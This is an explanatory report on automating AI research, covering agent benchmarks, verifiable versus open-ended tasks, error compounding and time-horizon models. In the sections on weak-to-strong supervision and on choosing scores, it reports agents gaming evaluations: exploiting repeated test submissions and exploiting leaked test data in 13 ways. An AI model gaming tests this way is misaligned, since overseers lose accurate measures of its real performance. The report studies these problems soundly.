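# The limits of automating AI research: errors, reliability and unpredictable capability gains

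## What would it mean to automate AI research?

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work of designing, building, testing and improving AI systems. The companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already hand over much of this work. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that studies advanced AI, described the state of automation at the end of November 2026 in its *Technical primer*. According to the primer, AI systems write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

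Most of these systems are agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a web browser. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop, sometimes for hours. At each step, the model chooses an action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result.

The idea that machines might build better machines is much older than AI agents. In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical essay, starts from that passage. Governments now take the prospect seriously. On 30 November 2026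 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited a letter from AISI to a parliamentary committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI described self-improvement without human involvement as "a lot closer in recent months", but also said it was highly uncertain about where the present course leads.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to worry about automating AI research. People would understand and control less of the research, and they would have less time to react to its results. The report records a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society.

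### One research project, step by step

Suppose a company has a model fresh from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. This example is invented, but the project is ordinary. Further training makes the model useful. One common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens the patterns of text that led to correct answers. Salvaggio notes that this tends to produce longer text. Someone on the team wonders whether the model needs the extra length.

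Researchers can make a mistake as early as choosing the question. The next model may be so cheap to run that the question no longer matters, or another group may have answered it last year. Nothing later in the project will reveal the mistake. The code will run and the graphs will look fine, but the team will have spent two months on something useless.

The team then forms a hypothesis. Suppose it suspects that the model uses much of its text to recheck steps it got right the first time, so a small penalty on length, applied only to correct answers, should shorten solutions without reducing accuracy. The hypothesis would be a mistake if no result could count against it ("shorter reasoning is sometimes better"), or if it overlooked something the team already knows, such as the fact that rechecking catches the model's slips. It would not be a mistake just because it turned out to be false,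 as many hypotheses in research do.

To test the idea, the team designs an experiment in which it will train two copies of the model, one with the penalty and one without. Both will have the same starting point, the same problems and the same amount of computing. The team will repeat this several times, because chance affects every training run, and test both copies on problems that neither has seen. Most design errors are unfair comparisons. If the team tunes the new method for a week and leaves the old one on its default settings, the new method will probably win, but that will be little evidence that it is better.

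Next, a person or an agent writes the code. A bug that crashes the program is harmless, but a misplaced line might apply the penalty to wrong answers as well, so that the model learns to give up early on hard problems. The run would still finish, and average length would fall as the hypothesis predicted.

The training runs on GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing in AI. GPU time is expensive, so the team tries the method on a small model first. Some mistakes simply waste that time, as when a job crashes overnight or restarts from the wrong saved copy. But a small trial can mislead even when everything works, because some methods' gains almost disappear at full scale. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a forum post that models AI research as a chain of steps, uses "transfer" to mean the share of a small-scale gain that remains at full scale.

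The next step is to analyse the results. The penalised model writes 30% less and scores half a point lower. With three runs of each kind, it is hard to tell whether that drop is noise, and a reader who hopes the penalty works will decide that it is. Somebody may also copy a figure from the wrong run's log. The measure may be poor too, since mathematics scores can hold up while explanations become too terse for users to follow. ronbodkin calls the link between the measured quantity and the real goal "validity", and expects AI to improve more slowly at judging validity than at judging transfer, because a team can check transfer by running the larger experiment.

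Researchers write up their work so that colleagues know what they did. A common flaw is leaving out failed attempts. For example, if six variants failed and the seventh worked, the report may present the seventh as though the team had predicted its success. At worst, the report contains a number that no run produced.

Last, the team decides whether to scale up the method, change it or drop it. It can drop a sound idea because of a bug in the code, or spend another month on one that doesn't work. The decision also supplies the next question, so the project repeats in a loop, and an early error can persist through several rounds before anyone finds it.

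Toner and colleagues divide AI research by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and choose among ideas, while research engineers write the code, watch the runs and fix the bugs. The two jobs overlap, since the scientist's tasks include interpreting unexpected results but analysing results counts as mostly engineering. They also arrange the work in levels, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then ideation, and strategy and leadership at the top.

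### What a program can check

Some of these mistakes are found within seconds and others never are, depending largely on the verifier, which is whatever checks a result, such as a test, a proof checker, an AI reviewer or a person. A verifiable task is one whose result a program can score automatically. "Make this training code run 20% faster without changing its output" is verifiable, because a program can time the code and compare the outputs. An open-ended task, such as "Find out whether the model's long solutions are worth shortening", has no automatic score, and the worker must also decide what would count as an answer. Much real work mixes the two. The code in the example could pass every test the team wrote and still penalise the wrong answers, if nobody thought to test for that.

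The distinction matters for training as well as checking. When a program can mark an answer, researchers can use the mark as a reward in training. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* gives this as the reason models do best in areas such as mathematics and coding. Salvaggio bases a sceptical argument on it. Because code is verifiable, this training method should produce rapid gains in coding, and those gains don't show that models are improving equally in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves, such as choosing hypotheses or deciding what evidence would settle a question. This seems a sound reason to expect those abilities to lag, but it doesn't indicate how long the lag would be, and skill at verifiable tasks may partly carry over to the rest.

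Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated attempts and changed conditions, as distinct from its best or average score. A system that solves a problem once in five tries has shown that it can solve it, but not that it can be left to work unsupervised. The experts whom AISI interviewed for its study of limitations were describing models older than today's, so their list of difficulties is more useful now than the performance levels they reported. The study makes two points about reliability that bear directly on research. Small errors in many successive steps can add up to a large failure, a problem that researchers now study through the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability. Models are also often confidently wrong, so a supervisor cannot check only the answers that the model sounds unsure about.

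### Assistance, delegation and full automation

People use the word "automation" for very different arrangements. In assistance, a person does the research and an AI system helps with parts of it. Toner and colleagues quote an example from Anthropic, whose security engineers give the company's coding agent the error records from a failing system. Problems that used to take 10 to 15 minutes of reading now take about a third of the time. In delegation, a person hands over a whole task and reviews the result. One company employee at the CSET workshop described using internal AI tools to build around a thousand environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built without them. In full automation, AI systems drive the entire process, including choosing what to work on.

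Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that accelerates AI research as automation. They deliberately do not separate helping a researcher from replacing one, which is reasonable because real workflows mix the two. AISI uses the term more narrowly, for the growing delegation of research work. The claim that a company "is automating AI research" is therefore not very informative without details of which steps the company has handed over and who checks them. Companies' own figures need the same care. When Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged, the figure covers only one step of research, writing code.

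Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve their successors, which in turn improve theirs, with little or no human work. AISI's definition stresses that the research needs no human intervention. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* stresses compounding, in which a system improves its own design, training or code, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Either can occur without the other. A laboratory could run without human researchers but progress slowly because each improvement was harder to find than the last, or it could speed up year after year with people still involved.

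### What could slow it down

AISI says that progress could slow down as well as speed up, and that it is uncertain how far and how fast automation will go. Participants in the CSET workshop kept misunderstanding one another until they laid out how each imagined the process. This produced four pictures of automation, each more detailed than AISI's.

In the "explosion" version, AI systems take over a growing fraction of the work, each gain in speed helps to remove the next obstacle, and a productivity boost of 20% eventually becomes tenfold and then a thousandfold. The "fizzle" version has the same growing automation, but the research yields too little per unit of effort and computing to keep the process going, and capabilities level off. A third picture borrows Amdahl's law from computer science. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the steps follow one another,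 the whole goes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 80% of a project's work (*p*) 10 times as fast (*s*), the whole project runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the automated part took no time, the project would run only 5 times as fast, because people would still do the remaining fifth at their old pace. Finally, in the "expanding pie" scenario, researchers keep discovering that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress may then be very fast while people remain central to it.

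Toner and colleagues name three possible bottlenecks. Some tasks may stay hard to automate, particularly messy, vaguely specified ones. Computing power may run short. Systems that can do AI research may also lack the data to do much in other fields, which would limit their effects on the wider world more than it would limit AI research itself.

Computing power limits how much extra labour can speed up research, because testing ideas requires GPUs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research labour *L* and computing for experiments *C* matter equally, so that the rate of discovery grows with √(*L* × *C*). If *C* stays fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labour. This is a weaker constraint than Amdahl's law, because adding labour keeps raising the rate without a ceiling, but the labour required grows steeply, and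 grows further as the easy discoveries run out.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, discuss the same difficulty and a second one, that training each new generation of models can take months. They think both would slow progress but not necessarily stop it, because better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. They estimate from historical data that AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If that continued after full automation, progress could accelerate even with a fixed stock of computers. The trend might not continue, though, because the data come from a period when people did the research and computing power grew quickly.

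### Why shared evidence did not settle it

Participants with strong views at the CSET workshop fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people in every field. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and warrants preparation now, but disagreed widely about how likely it is.

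Toner and colleagues found that more data might not settle the disagreement, because each side could fit the other's evidence into its own view. At the time, models were poor at operating a mouse and keyboard. Somebody who expected slow progress could read this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while somebody who expected fast progress could blame bad software tools and predict that performance would jump once they improved. Signs of fast progress can also be read both ways. If AI takes over more research tasks each year, one observer sees progress accelerating. Another replies that those tasks were the easiest to describe and score, so the field is only moving faster toward the point where progress stalls.

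Neither reply is unreasonable. Both concern tasks that AI has not yet taken over, and these are the tasks with the fewest measurements. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for ideation and strategy, the top two rungs of their ladder, and warned that evidence of progress on them might appear only shortly before full automation.

### Three claims about limits

The claim that AI can't really do research is too vague to test. It usually means one of three things, and a sceptic can be right about any one and wrong about the others.

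- Agents err too often. This is a claim about rates: how frequently an agent fails at a given kind of task, and whether it fails on the same task tomorrow after succeeding today.
- Their errors cost too much to catch. An agent that gets a piece of GPU code wrong nine times in ten is still a bargain if an automatic test throws out the nine. An agent that designs sound experiments nineteen times in twenty may be a bad one, if finding the twentieth takes a senior researcher as long as designing all of them would have.
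- Nobody can foresee when either will change. A company could know its agents' error rate and its bill for checking to the last decimal, and still have no idea whether next spring's model will halve them or leave them where they are.

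## How well do AI agents do research work that can be scored automatically?

Most AI systems that do automatically scored research run the same loop:

1. Start with a program that works, and record its score.
2. Propose a change. A language model reads the program and the earlier results, then edits the code.
3. Run the edited program.
4. Score it with an evaluator that the model cannot edit.
5. Keep the new version if the score improved, and discard it otherwise. Go back to step 2.

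In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a very simple automated research setup called autoresearch. According to VentureBeat, the agent gets the training script of a small language model and about five minutes of GPU time per experiment. It keeps a change if the validation loss falls, meaning the model has become better at predicting text it was not trained on. One overnight run completed 126 experiments. The agent can edit only one file and cannot change the data loading or evaluation code, according to the developer blog techntrek (2026). Out of about 700 attempted changes, the agent kept 20. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that these changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, and that they also worked on a model with twice as many layers.

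Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs instead of only the best one. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model modifies some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. The user also supplies instructions and a first program. Only correct programs with high scores go back into the database, but the ranking also favours variety, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). Variety helps because a mediocre program may be a better starting point than the current best one. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication code among AlphaEvolve's uses.

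Some arithmetic shows why so many failures are tolerable. If each proposal has an independent probability *p* of being a real improvement, the chance of finding at least one in *n* proposals is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In Karpathy's run, 20 of 700 experiments succeeded, so the success rate *p* was about 0.029. At that rate, 100 experiments would produce at least one improvement about 94% of the time, and nobody would have to read the failures because the scoring is automatic.

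This assumes that the score is right. Training runs are noisy, and a loop that keeps every change that raises the score will also keep some that were only lucky. If 5% of useless changes passed by luck, 700 attempts would produce about 34 false improvements alongside the 20 real ones. A long search can also fit the quirks of the data it is scored on. Shin (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used a loop like Karpathy's to search for ways of combining economic forecasts. Several runs beat the standard methods during the search, but not all of them did so on data that Shin withheld until the search ended. It is therefore hard to judge an agent's score without knowing which data its designers held out.

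### From Kaggle to new methods

Two early tests compared agents with people at machine-learning engineering. OpenAI's MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. Agents prepare the data, train a model and submit predictions, and the human leaderboards show how they would have placed (*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, 2026). The best performer in the first study was OpenAI's o1-preview, now long superseded, running in a scaffold called AIDE, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026). In RE-Bench, agents and human experts worked on seven research-engineering problems under time limits (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). Newer tests more closely resemble the work AI companies do on their own models.

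*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a freshly pretrained model into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark, web access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, but no starter code or training data. The test uses four base models and seven benchmarks, which cover skills such as mathematics, coding and function calling (writing correct commands to other software). The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models before post-training and 51.1% for the finished versions released by the models' developers, which served as the human comparison.

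In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 recovered from a bad decision. It had to teach a base model to write short Python functions, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished training, repaired a missing file that had stopped the evaluation, and then trained again on 30,000. The base model had solved none of the problems in a first check, and the final model solved 37%. The agent's model calls cost $4.62.

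The 7.5% starting point makes the gains look larger than they are. Base models often fail because they don't answer in the required format, and their average rose to 18.1% when Rank and colleagues showed them a few worked examples. Only five of the agent set-ups beat that. But on narrow targets, agents sometimes beat the official models. One agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, where Google's own version scored 67%. The agent had a much easier job, because it was training for a single benchmark while Google was training for general use.

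Newer agents do considerably better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) includes results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised that model's score from 4.5% to 36.5%, closing about 79% of the gap to the official version's 44.8%. The 36.5% is not directly comparable with the earlier 23.2%, which is an average over four base models. The agent's version scored higher than the official one on function calling (93.5% against 84%) but much lower on the creative-writing benchmark (13.6% against 49.2%). Other teams have raised scores by giving the loop more structure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one such system, DataMaster, which keeps a tree of alternative datasets and a record of what worked.

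An agent can do all of this with known techniques. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, set out to test whether agents can invent methods. Each of their 140 tasks asks for a better version of one component, such as an optimiser or a training objective, and locks the rest of the code. The agent sees at least three strong human methods and has to beat them in at least three settings, for example on different datasets. Where an agent could change the model's size, Lyu and colleagues capped it, because a bigger model can score higher without any better idea behind it. On each measure the weakest human method gets 0 and the strongest 50. A task's score is the geometric mean over its *K* settings,

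*S* = (*S*₁ × *S*₂ × … × *S*ₖ)^(1/*K*),

so that success in one setting cannot make up for failure in another.

The best human methods averaged 42.6, which is below 50 mainly because different methods score best on different measures. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28.1 on its first attempts and 36.0 on its final ones, after at most three tests per task. It scored higher than the human methods in optimisation and theory (50.1 to 41.3) and in robotics, but lower in most fields. Lyu and colleagues ran these tests in the first half of 2026, and today's models would probably score higher.

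More searching did not reliably close the gap. Lyu and colleagues ran longer searches in which the system could see its scores in only two of the three settings. Scores held steady or rose in those two settings but fell in the hidden one. In another experiment, they let agents divide a computing budget among small and large trial runs, as people who pretrain language models have to. Only one of the five models, GPT-5.4, improved with this added choice.

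### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and its past records allow agents to be compared with humans. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 attempts by agents running 18 different models. This version of the contest involves training a 124-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed human record was 2,600. They had eight H200 GPUs per run, no internet access and, in the longest runs, more than a week.

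Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, 82% of the way from the starting recipe to the human record. Claude Opus 5 came second with 2,920. To claim a record, an agent had to train with its recipe eight times, on random seeds it could not choose, and reach an average loss below 3.27859. Prime Intellect set the threshold slightly under 3.28 so that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand tries. Luck still affected the search, and two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

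No run produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found the same good ideas, and they differed mainly in how they tested them. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one run with an unlucky seed, or treated a crash they had caused as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and returned to rejected ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that had each hurt results alone, and found some pairs that helped. Experimental judgement therefore matters even when a clear score shows which recipe to keep, because the agent still has to choose which experiment to run next.

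In the spring, agents had already beaten a human baseline in this contest. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, against the human baseline of 2,990. Prime Intellect suspected that agents with access to other people's entries relied on them too much, so it cut off the internet in August. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, from the company Intology, agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress and spent most of their computing on tuning numerical settings. That percentage is not directly comparable with Fable 5's 82%, because it covers a different stretch of human progress and the agents had less than three days.

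### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study the problem with a small model standing in for the human supervisor and a larger one as the student. The student learns from labels that the small model wrote, many of them wrong, and the aim is to get it to perform as if it had learned from correct labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents working in parallel. The measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

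PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score).

A PGR of 0 means the student performs no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not hurt the student's performance. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. Their task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer.

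Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, chose its own experiments and shared findings with the others through a forum. The agents did better when each began with a different research direction. Otherwise, most soon settled on the same few approaches, such as having the student train on its own answers.

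One of their ideas was to treat the supervisor's labels as unreliable. The method estimates how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example, combines this estimate with the student's prediction to get a corrected label, trains the student on the corrected labels, and repeats the process twice. It recovered 0.78 of the gap.

The agents never saw the test labels, and part of the test data came from different sources than the training data. But they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so over time they were choosing methods by their test scores, and some agents exploited this to raise their scores improperly. The 0.97 therefore probably overestimates how well the method would do on fresh data. People could also score higher than the human figure, since the two researchers were tuning old methods rather than looking for new ones.

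Tests on other tasks are better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' ideas to judging mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting settings but not the methods. The best idea worked on both, and the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. They then tried the label-correcting method, which had recovered most of the gap on a small model, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the larger model's own judgements poorly, and they had tried only one way of doing it.

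### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) held out much more for testing. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and each search lasted up to 48 hours.

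The agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

and combined the shares with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved got zero overall. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. A second AI system read the code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

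The agents did not know that each failure had one more benchmark. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method that led the agents' own leaderboard beat the untrained model. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden scores to pick one method per failure for further tests, so those later tests are cleaner evidence than the hidden scores. In conversations with Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns, the chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost every case. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Much of the success therefore depended on people having picked a varied set of benchmarks.

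For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each set of benchmarks. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. This is weaker evidence of superior research ability than it sounds, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues give the same caveat, and conclude that agents can supply promising methods on a scale people can't match.

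More surprisingly, in the other comparison the agents did about equally well whether they started from a human idea or chose their own starting point, with 30 new runs for each. For problems like these, where benchmarks already define success, an experienced researcher's suggestion about where to begin seems to add little.

### AIDE², a scaffold that agents improve

The same loop can also modify the agent itself. AIDE, Weco's scaffold that did well on MLE-bench, treats machine-learning engineering as a search through a tree of candidate programs. In 2026 Weco added an outer loop that rewrites AIDE and keeps the versions that do better research on a fixed budget, as AI Engineer describes. Weco calls the whole system AIDE².

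According to the technology site Noqta, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the changes, while the AIDE agents ran on a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, which allowed more trials for the same money. Over eight days and 100 steps, the system rejected about 90% of the proposed changes and found seven successively better versions. The best one outperformed the version Weco's engineers had been improving for two years, including on benchmarks the outer loop had not used.

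The outer loop can change the inner agent's code, including its tools and instructions. It cannot retrain either language model, and people still set the goal, the tests and the budget. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) (roughly, "How is AI learning, step by step, to improve itself?") stresses this limit and finds no public evidence that the improved AIDE was better than the old one at making the next improvement, which recursive self-improvement would require. Seven improvements in a row don't show this, because an outer loop that never got better could have found all seven. A direct test would run the improved and original versions as the outer loop, with the same task and budget, and compare what they found.

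### Choosing the question and the score

In all these experiments, people decided what to improve and how to measure it, which can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. The design of the interface also matters. AI Engineer reports that in a Weco experiment on fraud detection, a loosely designed interface let the agent see the test data, which it exploited in 13 ways, and that a stricter interface stopped this completely. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming them.

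Some parts of research may never have a convenient score. In the invented project on shortening a model's reasoning, an agent running in a loop could find the best length penalty overnight without noticing that the question no longer mattered. Kirgis and colleagues argue that improving a score step by step also can't lead an agent to recognise that its approach has failed and that it should start over. To test this kind of work, they gave agents the central questions of unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the answers.

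## How does the chance of failure grow with the length of a task?

An agent running a research project may take thousands of actions, and a mistake in one of them can spoil everything that follows. To estimate the risk, suppose that every step has the same chance *e* of going wrong, that the steps are independent, and that one error ruins the whole task. The agent has to get every step right, so the probabilities multiply, and its chance of completing *n* steps is

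(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e*, the chance of failure at each step, is 1%, the agent completes 10 steps about 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

Setting the formula equal to one half gives the length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

*n*₅₀ = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *e*) ≈ 0.69 / *e*.

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of completing a task without an error falls to about 50% at 69 steps. At a 0.5% error rate, it takes 138 steps to fall that far, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would look like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long. For this reason, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short-task benchmarks can give a false impression of slowing progress.

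Agents also repair some of their errors. If an agent catches and fixes a share *r* of them, only *e*(1 − *r*) per step does lasting damage, and the chance of success becomes

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

If each step has a 1% chance of error and 90% of errors are repaired, a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without repairs. The task length with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693, and repairing 95% of errors would double that to about 1,386. This calculation leaves out the time that repairs take and the new errors they can introduce.

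An agent can fix an error only if it notices it. The Claude Opus 4.5 agent that started training on too much data could recover because its job timed out, which signalled a problem. In the invented project on shortening a model's reasoning, the misplaced line that penalised wrong answers would have produced no such signal.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

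METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert estimate where METR has no reliable timings. An agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for reward hacking (raising the measured score in a way that does not serve the measure's purpose) and rescore runs where they find it.

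METR next fits a logistic curve to the results, with task length on a logarithmic scale. If *t* is the human time, the curve is

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls around it. To find the 80% horizon, METR looks for the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can replace an experienced employee for two hours, because the people METR times are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and the tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because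 many people could do them in parallel.

The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and it is easy to misread as the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task picked at random from this group would have roughly even odds of success, but for most of the individual tasks the outcome was close to certain.

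### The half-life model

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, calls this chance the hazard rate. A constant hazard works like radioactive decay, so

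success = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

and the 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of the task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the compounding formula again, with minutes of human work in place of steps.

The model gives a horizon for any required success rate *p*:

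*T*ₚ = *h* × log₂(1/*p*).

If the 50% horizon is 10 hours, the 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours and the 99% horizon is about 9 minutes. Using the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025, Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. That delay is about six doublings, so it would be less than two years if horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's latest figures suggest.

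Ord compared the half-life curve with METR's fitted curves for six agents. The half-life curve fitted better for some agents and worse for others. Overall it fitted about as well, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is about 0.25. The half-life model predicts 0.32, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

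People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also suggested a more mundane explanation, that METR's human curve combines people of different ability, and the strongest people account for a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer.

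### Whether the risk falls during a task

Ord later gave up the constant hazard after Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve, the next simplest curve in survival analysis. It adds one number, *κ*:

success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*κ*).

When *κ* is 1, this is the half-life model. When *κ* is lower, the hazard appears to decline as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). Agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

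For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the choice of curve matters little for tasks of about 10 hours but a lot for much shorter or longer ones. In this example, METR's curve has *β* = 1, about the value that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons imply, and the Weibull curve has *κ* = 0.6, the low end of Hamilton's range for AI.

| | Half-life model | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
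| Longest task at 99% success | 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Longest task at 80% success | 3.2 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 33% | 35% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |

Every figure in the 99% row is extrapolated. METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Ord's revised view is less encouraging for anyone who needs 99% reliability, because a declining hazard makes the 99% horizon shorter.

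The hazard can appear to fall as tasks get longer even if it is constant within every task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Hamilton's result therefore doesn't show that an agent that survives the start of a task becomes less likely to fail as it continues. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks with 90% probability and the other half with 10%, for an average of 50%. If each task's hazard is constant, the two-hour versions have success rates of 81% and 1%. The average is then 41%, higher than the 25% that a single half-life would predict. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

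Zhao proves the stronger result that, if METR's curve or a Weibull curve describes how success varies with task length, even a perfect measurement of that curve could not rule out a hazard that rises within each task. The distinction matters when restarting an agent. If the risk fell during a run, a restart would return the agent to the stage where it is most likely to fail, whereas if tasks merely differ in difficulty, a restart loses only the work already done.

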